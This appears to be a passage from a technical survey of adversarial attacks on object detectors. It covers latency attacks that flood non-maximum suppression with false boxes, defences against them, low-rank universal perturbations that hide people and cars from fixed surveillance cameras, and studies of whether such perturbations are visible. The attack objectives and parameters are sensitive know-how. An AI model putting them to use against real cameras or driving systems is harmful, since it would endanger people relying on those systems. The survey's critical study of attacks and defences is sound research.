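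Wu and colleagues' universal perturbation works at full strength from the first frame, but it did less damage than the carried-over perturbation. It has to suit every frame, while the carried-over one can adjust to the current frame. They computed the universal perturbation on Map 2 because perturbations from that map generalised best to all seven maps, so its results are probably slightly optimistic.

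They also note that the false objects were mostly birds with YOLOv3 and chairs with YOLOv4. Vehicle-tracking systems often discard both classes before they reach the tracker, but the box counts used in 2022 would have included each false bird as a success.

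## Universal perturbations that flood a detector with boxes, 2022 onward

False boxes like the ones Wu and colleagues fabricated also slow a detector, because NMS has to compare candidate boxes with one another. A latency attack uses this delay to make the detector's results arrive too late.

### Why more boxes take more time

A set of n boxes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That is 4,950 pairs for 100 boxes and 49,995,000 for 10,000 boxes, so multiplying the number of boxes by 100 can multiply the number of comparisons by about 10,000. NMS compares every pair only if it deletes no boxes. If all 10,000 boxes coincide, it can delete all but the highest-scoring one after 9,999 comparisons.

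*Phantom Sponges* mistakenly gives the worst case as factorial. When each round removes only the box it keeps, the number of comparisons is (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1, which equals the quadratic formula above.

The number of comparisons also depends on the boxes' classes, because plain NMS compares boxes only within a class. For example, 10,000 boxes spread evenly over 80 classes make only 620,000 pairs. An attacker can force more comparisons by putting every false box in one class. A common faster implementation moves the classes apart in coordinate space and processes all boxes together, so the attacker no longer needs to choose a class.

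On a GPU, the number of boxes entering NMS matters much more than the number it keeps. Chen, Chen and colleagues timed both on synthetic boxes for *Overload* (2023) and fitted the formula

time = s × (n² + kn)

where k is the number of boxes kept and s depends on the hardware. Keeping every box instead of almost none only doubles the time, while ten times as many incoming boxes multiply it by a hundred. The formula applies only above a certain number of boxes. Below that, fixed overheads dominate and the time hardly changes.

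### Phantom Sponges

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues designed the universal perturbation in *Phantom Sponges* for live camera frames. The loss has three terms, with weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃:

- **Number of candidates (λ₁).** A candidate needs a score of 0.25 to reach NMS. Each candidate below that adds its shortfall to the loss, so a score of 0.05 adds 0.20. A candidate that has passed the threshold adds nothing.
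- **Area (λ₂).** The average area of the boxes that pass, as a share of the image. As in Daedalus, shrinking the boxes helps them survive NMS.
- **Original detections (λ₃).** For each box in the clean output, 1 minus its highest IoU with any box in the attacked output.

The weights λ₁ and λ₃ add up to 1, so more emphasis on flooding means less on keeping the original detections.

After each gradient step, the attack projects the perturbation back to an L2 norm of at most 30 or 70. For a 640×640 colour image on the 0–1 scale, these limits allow root-mean-square changes of about 7 and 16 grey levels. Changing every value by 8 grey levels would give an L2 norm of 34.8.

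Shapira and colleagues trained the perturbation on 1,500 driving images from the BDD dataset and tested it on 500 others, using the small version of YOLOv5 and a laptop GPU. These are their results with λ₂ = 10. Recall is the share of the original detections that survive.

| L2 budget | λ₁ | Boxes entering NMS | NMS time | Total time | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | – | 80 | 2.2 ms | 24.0 ms | 100% |
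| 30 | 0.6 | 9,000 | 13.0 ms | 34.8 ms | 77% |
| 30 | 0.8 | 10,800 | 15.5 ms | 37.3 ms | 66% |
| 30 | 1.0 | 12,800 | 21.1 ms | 42.9 ms | 36% |
| 70 | 0.6 | 9,600 | 13.8 ms | 35.6 ms | 70% |
| 70 | 0.7 | 13,800 | 20.3 ms | 42.1 ms | 56% |
| 70 | 0.8 | 16,000 | 25.8 ms | 47.6 ms | 45% |
| 70 | 1.0 | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 58.9 ms | 18% |

A larger distortion budget preserves more detections only when the attacker wants a long delay. At about 42 milliseconds, a budget of 70 preserves 56% of the detections, compared with 36% for a budget of 30. At about 35 milliseconds, the smaller budget preserves more, 77% against 70%.

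Random noise gives some idea of how much damage comes from the size of the perturbation alone. At a budget of 30, noise left 54% of the detections, fewer than the attack left with λ₁ = 0.6. At 70, it left 15%. The noise did not slow the detector at either budget.

The area term adds little to processing time. At a budget of 70 with λ₁ = 1, 18,800 boxes took 34.7 milliseconds without the term and 35.8 milliseconds with λ₂ = 20. This fits the finding that processing time depends mostly on the number of incoming boxes.

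Shapira and colleagues argue that preserving the original detections lets the attack go unnoticed for longer. But recall does not account for false boxes, and small boxes are the kind that survive NMS. Anyone who looked at the output would see the boxes for the original cars among many false ones. The researchers list removing the false boxes from the final output as future work.

A perturbation computed on YOLOv5 alone did not slow YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, but it made them miss many objects. A perturbation trained on all three detectors together slowed them all, though it was weaker on YOLOv5. The table gives the number of boxes entering NMS, with recall in brackets.

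| Computed on | L2 budget | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 30 | 60 (69%) | 40 (55%) | 9,000 (77%) |
| All three | 30 | 6,700 (75%) | 6,000 (74%) | 5,200 (82%) |
| YOLOv5 | 70 | 10 (10%) | 5 (5%) | 19,200 (18%) |
| All three | 70 | 14,500 (15%) | 11,800 (10%) | 13,400 (29%) |

In *Phantom Sponges*, a perturbation trained on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 did not slow YOLOv3. The paper's supplement concludes that an attacker doesn't need to know which version the victim uses, but that is true only if the victim's version was among those used in training.

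The attack preserves detections best when objects tend to appear in the same part of the image. In driving footage, it placed false boxes at the sides rather than in the centre. At a budget of 30, it sent 9,000 boxes to NMS on BDD images, but only 3,000 on the more varied photographs of Pascal VOC.

The researchers added the BDD perturbation to 15 driving video clips from another dataset, LISA. The time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which reduced the frame rate from about 40 to 16 frames per second. They call this a 251% increase in time, but it is an increase of about 152%, to 2.5 times the original. They used the strongest setting for this test, with a budget of 70 and no term to preserve detections.

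### Overload

Chen and colleagues' Overload attack drops the terms for area and original detections and only raises confidence scores, which avoids the computation needed to track overlaps between thousands of boxes. Their "spatial attention" method divides the image into a grid and reduces the step size in cells that are already full or that produce no more boxes, so the perturbation concentrates on cells with room for more.

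Overload computes a separate perturbation for each image. On an Nvidia V100, a data-centre GPU, a batch of 16 images took about three minutes, or 11 seconds per image. This is too slow to attack live video, but an attacker could prepare images this way and send them to a server.

The main tests used 1,000 COCO images of 640×640 pixels on a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras. YOLOv5 can produce at most 25,200 boxes at this size. Overload made the small version (YOLOv5s) send more than 20,000 of them to NMS on over 90% of the images. The median time per image rose from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds. In a pipeline that processed all the images in turn, the average rose from 23 to 230 milliseconds, the tenfold slowdown that the paper reports. Attacking only a quarter of the images reduced the rate from 43.5 to 12.3 frames per second.

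Chen and colleagues varied the overlap threshold of NMS to check that the number of surviving boxes has little effect on the time taken. With YOLOv5s, the median image kept 550 boxes at one extreme of the threshold and 24,381 at the other, but the time rose only from 200 to 245 milliseconds. With the smaller YOLOv5n, the median times were 52, 129, 61 and 139 milliseconds as the threshold rose, so something other than the number of boxes was also affecting the measurements.

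Overload reached about 20,000 boxes with an L2 budget of 15 and kept 44% of the original detections. Phantom Sponges needed a budget of 70 to reach a similar number and kept 18%. Much of this gap probably comes from Phantom Sponges using the same perturbation for every image. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison because the attacks have different goals.

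### Hardware and deadlines

The same YOLOv5s experiment on four GPUs gave very different slowdowns:

| GPU | Clean | Attacked | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16 ms | 54 ms | 3.4 times |
| A10 | 14 ms | 52 ms | 3.7 times |
| 1080 Ti | 11 ms | 62 ms | 5.6 times |
| Jetson NX | 23 ms | 230 ms | 10 times |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, traced the difference to separate bottlenecks. Small embedded GPUs have too few cores to compute the overlaps quickly. Desktop GPUs compute them fast enough but spend most of the time moving data between the GPU and the main processor. A faster GPU therefore reduces the delay but doesn't remove it.

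Monteuuis and colleagues (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, give the most sceptical assessment of these attacks, calling them "just fantasy" in their current form. They retested Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, a later variant of Phantom Sponges, and Overload on seven hardware platforms and 15 YOLO models. According to Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, none of the attacks transferred between YOLO versions or model sizes. The universal perturbations also failed when the dataset changed, even from one driving dataset to another. This conflicts with the original video test, in which a perturbation made from BDD slowed the detector on clips from LISA. That test used a strong setting, which may explain the difference.

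Monteuuis and colleagues tested the effect of hardware less directly, by timing NMS on synthetic boxes and comparing the results with deadlines of 100 to 500 milliseconds. They concluded that no attack could produce enough boxes to miss those deadlines when NMS runs on a GPU. But whether the delays matter depends largely on the deadline. Overload's 230 milliseconds on the Jetson NX would miss a deadline of 100, and even the mildest attack in the Phantom Sponges table takes longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second.

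The threat is also smaller for newer models. YOLOv5 produces up to 25,200 candidates and YOLOv8 about 8,400, which lowers the maximum number of pairs from 318 million to 35 million. The sceptical study found that, with NMS running on an ordinary processor, an attack could delay YOLOv5 by two seconds but YOLOv8 by less than half a second.

Newer attacks have not clearly improved the trade-off between delay and recall. *Groundswell*, by Gu, Gao and colleagues, steers false boxes towards regions where they disturb the original detections least. On a desktop GPU, it multiplied YOLOv5's total time by 2.7 with 18% recall and by 1.6 with 64% recall. Phantom Sponges had multiplied it by 2.5 with 18% recall and by 1.75 with 56% recall. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs and the figures don't account for how visible the perturbations are.

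### Limiting the number of boxes

A cap on the number of boxes can protect NMS only if it applies before NMS runs. The widely used Ultralytics software has caps both before and after NMS. The first is 30,000 boxes, more than YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 can produce at the usual image size, so it never takes effect at that size. The second keeps 300 detections by default.

Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the second cap from 300 to 10, which cut the output under attack from 152–300 boxes to 6–8. They counted this as a successful defence. As Gu, Gao and colleagues point out, NMS has already run by the time this cap applies, so the result doesn't show that NMS ran any faster. The lower cap does protect whatever uses the detections next, such as a tracker.

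A cap of 1,000 boxes before NMS would limit it to comparing 499,500 pairs, about 1/640 of YOLOv5's maximum. In the clean images that Chen and colleagues list, at most 234 boxes per image reached NMS, so ordinary scenes would stay well under the cap. Crowded scenes might exceed it, and Wang and colleagues object that no single limit suits every application.

With a cap on the number of boxes, false boxes could also displace real ones. Phantom Sponges stops rewarding a box once its score reaches 0.25, so a cap that keeps the highest-scoring boxes would probably keep a car detected at 0.9. An attacker who knew about the cap could raise the false scores, as Overload's objective already does. A time limit has a more basic flaw, because interrupting the detector causes the failure the attacker wanted.

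### Training against false boxes

Wang and colleagues trained the detector on attacked images to reject false boxes. They found that latency attacks fill the background before they add boxes on top of real objects, so their method, Underload, gives the background extra weight. Underload raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX.

They also calculate how many boxes a device can handle. If NMS takes an² + bn milliseconds and t milliseconds remain after the network has run, the limit is

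n < (−b + √(b² + 4at)) / 2a

The printed formula omits the −b and has a minus sign before 4at, so a device with more time to spare would be allowed fewer boxes.

### Detectors without NMS

Removing NMS makes the detector's running time constant, but a tracker that uses its output still has to match every detection with existing tracks. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked this matching step. Their universal perturbation raises the number of detections and spreads them across the image, so that the tracker cannot merge them into a few tracks. They computed one perturbation for each detector on driving videos from the KITTI dataset and tested it on 593 other frames, using a Jetson AGX Orin.

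The detector's running time stayed within 1% of normal. The table shows how many times longer detection and tracking together took than normal, and the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline. The budgets limit the L-infinity norm of the perturbation.

| Detector | Tracker | Slowdown at 8/255 | Missed | Slowdown at 32/255 | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47 | 0% | 6.90 | 62% |
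| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11 | 0% | 13.54 | 100% |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18 | 0% | 3.10 | 0% |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37 | 0% | 5.09 | 72% |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09 | 0% | 1.90 | 26% |
| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11 | 0% | 2.19 | 78% |

At the usual budget of 8 grey levels (8/255), the attack had a measurable effect but did not cause these trackers to miss the deadline. Serious delays began at 16/255, where YOLO26 with OC-SORT took 5.17 times as long as normal and missed the deadline in 69% of frames. The results also vary between training runs. Two perturbations for RT-DETR, both with a budget of 8/255, raised the number of detections per frame from 22.8 to 36.8 in one case and 65.4 in the other.

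*TrackFlood* also tested a cap on the number of detections passed from the detector to the tracker. With RT-DETR, a cap of ten per frame reduced the slowdown from 1.08 to 1.01 times, but it also discarded 58% of the detections in clean frames. That loss outweighs the benefit, since the attack was not causing missed deadlines. The cap might be worthwhile against stronger attacks, but it was tested only at 8/255. It also doesn't fully limit the tracker's work, because unmatched tracks survive for 30 frames, and ten new false objects per frame could build up to about 300 tracks.

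## Low-rank universal perturbations for fixed cameras, 2025

AO-Exp, an October 2025 universal attack on video detectors, searches for a perturbation with a small nuclear norm that makes the detector miss objects in every frame of a fixed camera's footage. The nuclear norm is small when a perturbation consists of a few simple spatial patterns. Unlike the L2 and L-infinity norms, which stay the same when the perturbation's pixels are shuffled, it depends on where in the image the changes lie.

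### Singular values and spatial patterns

One colour channel of δ is a matrix D, with one number per pixel. The singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of patterns:

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each uᵢ is a unit vector with one number per image row, and each vᵢ is a unit vector with one number per image column. The pattern uᵢvᵢᵀ equals uᵢ(a) × vᵢ(b) at row a and column b. If uᵢ is constant and vᵢ alternates between plus and minus, the pattern is vertical stripes. If both alternate, it is a checkerboard. The singular value σᵢ is the strength of the pattern, and the rank of D is the number of singular values above zero.

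The patterns are perpendicular to one another, so the L2 norm of the channel (called the Frobenius norm for a matrix) is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, σ₁ + σ₂ + …. One singular value of 10 gives 10 for both norms. A hundred singular values of 1 also give an L2 norm of 10, but a nuclear norm of 100.

These four changes to a channel of 100×100 pixels, on the 0–1 scale, all have an L2 norm of 10:

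| Change | Largest change to a pixel | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical stripes of ±0.1 over the whole image | 0.1 | 10 |
| A solid block of 10×10 pixels, each changed by 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Random noise of ±0.1 | 0.1 | about 85 |
| A diagonal line of 100 pixels, each changed by 1 | 1 | 100 |

The stripes and the block are each a single pattern, while noise and diagonal lines need many patterns. A small nuclear norm therefore means that the perturbation has a simple layout in rows and columns. The perturbation can still be strong, since the block turns black pixels white.

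An attacker who wants few patterns could limit the rank directly, but rank takes only whole-number values, so it gives no useful gradient. *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024) describes the nuclear norm as the usual convex substitute. A penalty of λ times the nuclear norm adds λ to the objective for every unit of σ, however small σ is, so optimisation removes any pattern that lowers the attack's loss by less than λ per unit. A squared L2 penalty is almost zero for very weak patterns, so it leaves many of them in place.

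### Two low-rank attacks on classifiers

AO-Exp's designers compared it with two methods that other researchers had developed for image classifiers.

**Low-rank projected gradient descent (LoRa-PGD).** Savostianova and colleagues looked at the perturbations that ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) produces on 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These mostly changed only part of the image's singular values, so the perturbations were already close to low-rank. LoRa-PGD makes this a rule by writing each channel of δ as a product UV, where U has only r columns and V only r rows. The product can't have a rank above r. Each round has three steps:

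1. Multiply U by V, scale the product to the chosen size, add it to the image and clip the pixel values to their valid range.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to U and V.
3. Scale both gradients to length 1 and add them to U and V.

For a 224×224 channel with r = 22, about 10% of full rank, U and V together contain 9,856 numbers instead of 50,176. At r = 112, half of full rank, they contain as many numbers as the channel itself, so the factorisation no longer saves space.

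How strong low-rank perturbations look depends on which norm the comparison holds equal. Savostianova and colleagues measured these accuracies on three classifiers under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. "Robust" classifiers had undergone adversarial training.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 1.8% | 85.0% | 30.4% |
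| Rank 10%, same L2 norm as PGD | 8.0% | 88.6% | 35.5% |
| Rank 50%, same L2 norm | 1.7% | 86.1% | 34.2% |
| Rank 10%, same nuclear norm as PGD | 0.2% | 71.8% | 14.6% |
| Rank 50%, same nuclear norm | 0.1% | 82.2% | 20.8% |

Ordinary PGD did more damage than LoRa-PGD at equal L2 norms on all eight robust classifiers in the study, though usually by only a few points. LoRa-PGD was much stronger when the two were compared at equal nuclear norms. On the robust classifiers, its lowest-rank setting was then the strongest, although it had been the weakest at equal L2 norms.

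Much of this reversal follows from how the norms are calculated. A perturbation made of a single pattern with a nuclear norm of 100 has an L2 norm of 100, while one made of a hundred equally strong patterns with the same nuclear norm has an L2 norm of only 10. Matching the nuclear norm therefore lets the low-rank attack change the pixels more. The same issue affects the video results below.

**The Frank–Wolfe attack (FW-Nucl).** *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (2020) had proposed a limit on the nuclear norm, also known as the trace norm, and observed that the resulting perturbations blur the image. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2021), in *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method*, developed an attack of this kind in detail. Projecting onto a nuclear-norm limit requires a full singular value decomposition in every round. The Frank–Wolfe method, an old technique for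 optimisation under constraints, needs only the strongest pattern in the gradient:

1. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss and find its top singular vectors u₁ and v₁.
2. Form s = ε u₁v₁ᵀ, the perturbation of nuclear norm ε that raises the loss fastest according to that gradient.
3. Mix it into the current perturbation: δ becomes (1 − γ)δ + γs, with γ between 0 and 1.

A weighted average of two perturbations within the limit is also within the limit, so the method needs no projection step. For example, with a limit of ε = 40 and a weight of γ = 0.25, the first round gives a pattern with a nuclear norm of 10. The second round shrinks that pattern to 7.5 and adds another of 10, for a total nuclear norm of at most 17.5. Each round adds at most one pattern, so 30 rounds starting from a clean image give a perturbation of rank at most 30. Kazemi and colleagues clip the pixel values only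 once, at the end.

The paper also describes a version that divides the image into regions and perturbs the region where the gradient has the largest nuclear norm. This confines the blur to chosen parts of the image, and weights can allow more change in busy areas, where people are less likely to notice it.

Kazemi and colleagues want changes that a viewer would accept as an ordinary flaw in the picture, and they state that these need not be imperceptible. In their CIFAR-10 illustration, a nuclear norm of 3 was enough to fool the classifier. If all of that norm went into one pattern, the root-mean-square change over the image could reach 14 grey levels.

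More recent work applies low-rank structure to a network's intermediate features instead of to the pixels. *Low-Rank and Sparsity Are All You Need* splits these features into a low-rank part for the overall content and a sparse part for local details. Its attack on them is meant to transfer between models.

### How AO-Exp works

AO-Exp computes one δ for a whole clip. Like the universal attacks G-UAP and U-DOS, it has the same goal for every image, an empty output. In outline, it minimises

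Σₜ ℓ(xₜ + δ) + λ₁‖δ‖∗ + λ₂‖δ‖²_F

where the sum runs over the frames xₜ, ‖δ‖∗ is the nuclear norm and ‖δ‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The loss ℓ combines a foreground loss, a background loss and a confidence loss, covering the detector's evidence for objects, its evidence for background and its confidence scores. A lower total means fewer detections.

The nuclear norm penalty removes weak patterns, and the squared Frobenius norm penalty restrains the strongest ones. AO-Exp is a penalty method with fixed weights, like the 2018 attack that perturbs only a few frames of a video, and it sets no hard limit on the perturbation's size.

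The name stands for the optimiser, an adaptive, optimistic, exponentiated gradient method. An exponentiated method changes quantities by multiplying them instead of adding to them, and here those quantities are the singular values. The standard update of this type has three steps:

1. **Move to a logarithmic scale.** Decompose δ into its patterns and replace each singular value σᵢ with a ln(1 + σᵢ/b), where a and b are positive constants. Call the resulting matrix Z.
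2. **Take a gradient step.** Compute M = Z − (2gₜ − gₜ₋₁), where gₜ is the current gradient of the loss and gₜ₋₁ the previous one. A plain method would subtract gₜ. The optimistic version assumes that the gradient will keep changing as it has just done.
3. **Apply the penalties and return to the normal scale.** Decompose M into patterns with singular values mᵢ. Subtract λ₁ from each and set any negative result to zero. Then find the new σᵢ that satisfies a ln(1 + σᵢ/b) + 2λ₂σᵢ = max(mᵢ − λ₁, 0).

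The method is adaptive because a increases as gradients accumulate, which makes later steps smaller.

If a = 1, b = 0.1 and λ₁ = 0.5, and M has singular values of 5, 2 and 0.4, then subtracting λ₁ from each and setting negative results to zero leaves 4.5, 1.5 and 0.

| Singular value of M | After subtracting λ₁ | New σ with λ₂ = 0 | New σ with λ₂ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
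| 2 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strongest pattern is 2.5 times as strong as the next one in M, and about 26 times as strong after exponentiation returns the values to the normal scale. Exponentiation therefore concentrates the perturbation in a few patterns more than the nuclear-norm penalty does alone. The Frobenius penalty reduces the top value from 8.9 to 5.2 and barely changes the other.

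A rank-limited version keeps only the largest singular value in each update. Because the whole clip shares one δ, the number of decompositions per round doesn't grow with the number of frames, but the computation needed for the gradients does.

### Tests on surveillance video

The designers attacked Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that extends Faster R-CNN by also outlining each object. They used three collections of footage from fixed cameras:

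| Dataset | Content | Resolution | Scenes | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS 2009 | pedestrians | 768×576 | 7 | 795 frames (114 s) |
| EPFL-RLC | people in a university building | 1920×1080 | 3 | 5,000 frames (83 s) |
| CW4C | a road junction in Michigan | 1920×880, reduced to 960×440 | 15 | 7,200 frames (120 s) |

AO-Exp ran for 100 rounds and its rank-limited version for 50. LoRa-PGD also ran for 100 rounds, with a nuclear-norm budget of 60 and ranks of 10%, 50% and 100% of the maximum. The Frank–Wolfe attack ran for 30 rounds with a budget of 40.

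The main measure is the box ratio, which is the number of boxes the detector reports on the attacked clip divided by the number it reports on the clean clip. A ratio of 0 means no boxes are left, and a ratio above 1 means the attack added more boxes than it removed. The figures are averages over scenes.

| Attack | PETS, box ratio | PETS, nuclear norm | CW4C, box ratio | CW4C, nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
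| Frank–Wolfe | 1.04 | 36.5 | 0.82 | 39.4 |
| LoRa-PGD, rank 10% | 0.94 | 39.6 | 0.48 | 36.1 |
| LoRa-PGD, rank 50% | 0.67 | 60.9 | 0.41 | 65.2 |
| LoRa-PGD, rank 100% | 0.63 | 60.3 | 0.34 | 67.9 |
| AO-Exp | 0.06 | 41.3 | 0.19 | 37.9 |
| AO-Exp, rank-limited | 0.45 | 17.7 | 0.42 | 14.3 |

On PETS, AO-Exp removed 94% of the boxes on balance, while the best baseline removed 37%. The baseline's results also varied far more between scenes, with a standard deviation of 0.42 against 0.04 for AO-Exp. On CW4C, the gap was smaller, at 81% against 66%.

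On EPFL-RLC, AO-Exp again had the lowest box ratio, below one baseline's 0.31. Its nuclear norm was 27.5, compared with 31.6 to 43.5 for the baselines, and the rank-limited version reduced it to 4.7. But the dataset has only three camera views, so it gives little evidence of how much the results vary. The number of singular values AO-Exp kept had little effect on the box ratio on these views, though keeping more helped somewhat.

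The rank-limited version has a smaller norm than the full version but is a much weaker attack. On PETS, its nuclear norm was less than half that of the full version, but it left 45% of the boxes, more than seven times as many. It still beat every baseline on PETS. On CW4C, it left 42%, slightly more than LoRa-PGD at rank 50% and clearly more than LoRa-PGD at rank 100%.

AO-Exp's designers nevertheless rank both versions of it above all the baselines, based on an average of three measures. One of these is the nuclear norm, which AO-Exp penalises, so the ranking partly reflects what the attack was designed to do. The Frank–Wolfe perturbations still had a smaller nuclear norm than the full version of AO-Exp on PETS, and those of LoRa-PGD at rank 10% had a smaller one on both PETS and CW4C.

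The other measure of damage is accumulated overlap, which sums the IoU of every clean box with every box in the attacked output for each frame, then averages the sums over frames. It is a useful check on the box ratio, which stays at 1 if an attack hides five people and adds five false detections. But the sum has no fixed maximum: a clean frame with ten separate objects scores 10, and one with two scores 2. Values from busy and quiet scenes therefore shouldn't be averaged together. One baseline scored 2.72 on CW4C with a standard deviation of 2.61, and differences in traffic between the clips could account for much of that spread.

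### Are the baselines strong enough?

LoRa-PGD did best at 100% of full rank, where it is not a low-rank attack. Both methods restrict the nuclear norm, but LoRa-PGD's perturbations had a larger nuclear norm than AO-Exp's, so this does not explain AO-Exp's better results. On CW4C, LoRa-PGD's perturbations exceeded their budget of 60 on average. This may be because LoRa-PGD clips the pixel values after scaling the perturbation, which can break up a simple pattern and raise its nuclear norm.

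The baselines are an odd choice for a universal attack on a detector, since both come from work on single images and classifiers. The comparison omits G-UAP, which would have been a more natural baseline because it targets the region proposal network that Mask R-CNN shares with Faster R-CNN. It also omits TOG's universal attack, which would have shown whether a nuclear-norm penalty has any advantage over a plain L-infinity limit.

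It also includes no control using unoptimised stripes or checkerboards, which are single patterns with the smallest possible nuclear norm for their L2 norm. Testing stripes with the same nuclear norm as AO-Exp's perturbations would show how much of the damage comes from fitting δ to the detector and the scene.

### Does a small nuclear norm make a perturbation hard to see?

AO-Exp's designers call it stealthy, mainly based on its nuclear norm. The stripes and the solid block in the earlier table have the same nuclear and L2 norms, yet most people would notice the block at once. Savostianova and colleagues point out more generally that a perturbation can be small in one norm and still visible because it is large in another.

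Perturbations with the same nuclear norm can also change pixels by very different amounts. Suppose a perturbation to one 768×576 colour channel has a nuclear norm of 40, with pixel values on a 0–1 scale. Its root-mean-square change is about 15 grey levels if it is a single pattern, but about 0.6 grey levels if it is spread evenly over all 576 possible patterns.

The paper therefore also reports the mean absolute perturbation, which is the sum of the absolute changes in a pixel's three colour values, averaged over all pixels. AO-Exp reportedly does well on this measure too, which is better evidence that its perturbations are faint. The published values for the baselines include 4.0 on PETS and 14.6 on EPFL-RLC, so they can't be on the 0–1 scale, where the maximum would be 3. If the unit is grey levels, these are average changes of 1.3 and 4.9 per colour value.

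These figures also show that the two measures are only loosely related. The baselines had smaller nuclear norms on EPFL-RLC (32 to 44) than on PETS (37 to 61), yet two of them changed the EPFL-RLC pixels by about 14 on average, while all the baseline values reported for PETS were close to 4. An average over pixels, like the L2 norm, can hide a strong change in one corner. Neither the nuclear norm nor the average pixel change replaces a perceptual measure or a test with human viewers.

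The AO-Exp paper reports that the method's changes lie mainly in the background. That could make them less obvious on a fixed camera, where a static pattern on a wall may pass for dirt on the lens or poor compression. An operator who has watched the same wall for months might equally notice the pattern.

### One camera, one clip

AO-Exp fits δ to all the frames of a clip, and the measures are averages over those same frames, so the results appear to describe frames that the optimiser had already used. This is a fair test of whether one array can suppress detections throughout a scene, which is not obvious in advance, but it does not test whether the array works on unseen footage.

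An attacker who records a camera today wants to know whether the perturbation will work tomorrow. A simple test would be to fit δ to the first minute of a clip and measure its effect on the second. But the clips last about two minutes at most, so this test would not cover rain, nightfall or a different crowd.

A fixed camera makes the attack easier because the background stays the same, people and cars keep to the same paths, and their size depends mainly on where they are in the picture. The perturbation can therefore suit particular places in the frame instead of having to work everywhere. This fit is lost if someone turns or zooms the camera. The designers name the static camera as a limitation and suggest extending the attack to moving ones.

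In AO-Exp, low rank means a simple layout within a single image, but other work on fixed cameras uses the term for little change over time. To separate moving people from their surroundings, researchers turn each frame into one column of a large matrix and split the matrix into a low-rank part (the background, which hardly changes) and a sparse part (whatever moves). A perturbation that stays the same in every frame is already rank one over time, even if it looks like random noise.

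The penalty weights needed adjusting for each dataset. λ₁ was 0.1 on PETS and 0.75 on EPFL-RLC. The ratio of λ₁ to λ₂ was 10 on PETS, 150 on EPFL-RLC and 500 on CW4C. The designers acknowledge that the attack is sensitive to these weights. An attacker would have to tune them for each new camera, which would require access to the detector and recorded footage. The baselines kept the same budgets on all three datasets, so part of AO-Exp's lead may come from tuning.

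Penalties also make the size of the perturbation hard to predict. On PETS, AO-Exp's nuclear norm averaged 41.3 with a standard deviation of 16.6 across scenes, so its box ratio of 0.06 doesn't correspond to a single limit on the norm.

Removing 94% of the boxes may not be enough to hide a person from a tracking system. Under the two-second limit that Jia and colleagues used, AO-Exp would have to hide a person for 14 PETS frames in a row. If it had a 94% chance of succeeding in each frame, independently of the others, it would hide the person for all 14 only 42% of the time. The real figure could be much higher, because a fixed pattern probably fails in particular places rather than at random moments. The AO-Exp paper leaves tracking to future work.

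## How attack strength trades against visibility

Papers on adversarial attacks often call a perturbation imperceptible because its norm is small. Researchers have tested this assumption by showing people perturbed images, mostly ones made to fool classifiers.

### Do small norms mean invisible changes?

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small Lp-norm difference is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Two images can look alike even when the norm of their difference is large, and can look different even when it is small.

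Slight shifts and rotations can change an image by a large norm while leaving it looking much the same. When a photograph of a horse is rotated slightly, nearly every pixel takes a new value, but the picture looks similar. In two 32×32-pixel examples of such changes, the L2 norm was at least 15.8 and the L-infinity norm at least 0.87 on the 0–1 scale, far above the limits used in normal attacks.

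To test the second claim, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to choose one of ten labels for each image. Some saw original images, some saw ordinary adversarial examples, and others saw images changed by about the same amount but designed to mislead people as well as the network. The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

| Size of change | Images | Original | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people |
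|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4–5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity: 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The result is clear for these budgets, but the budgets are large. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 norm of 6 is a root-mean-square change of 28 grey levels, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a norm of 0.33 to produce a random wrong label. The L-infinity budget is about three times the usual 8 grey levels. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes might not mislead anyone. Their test also measures whether people can name the object, and a person can recognise a frog even when the noise is plainly visible.

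Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how strong a perturbation must be before people notice it. Participants used arrow keys to strengthen a perturbation on a photograph of a panda, macaw or cat until they could just see it. The analysis covered the 42 participants who passed the attention checks. If a norm measured visibility, every kind of change to a photograph would become noticeable at the same value of that norm.

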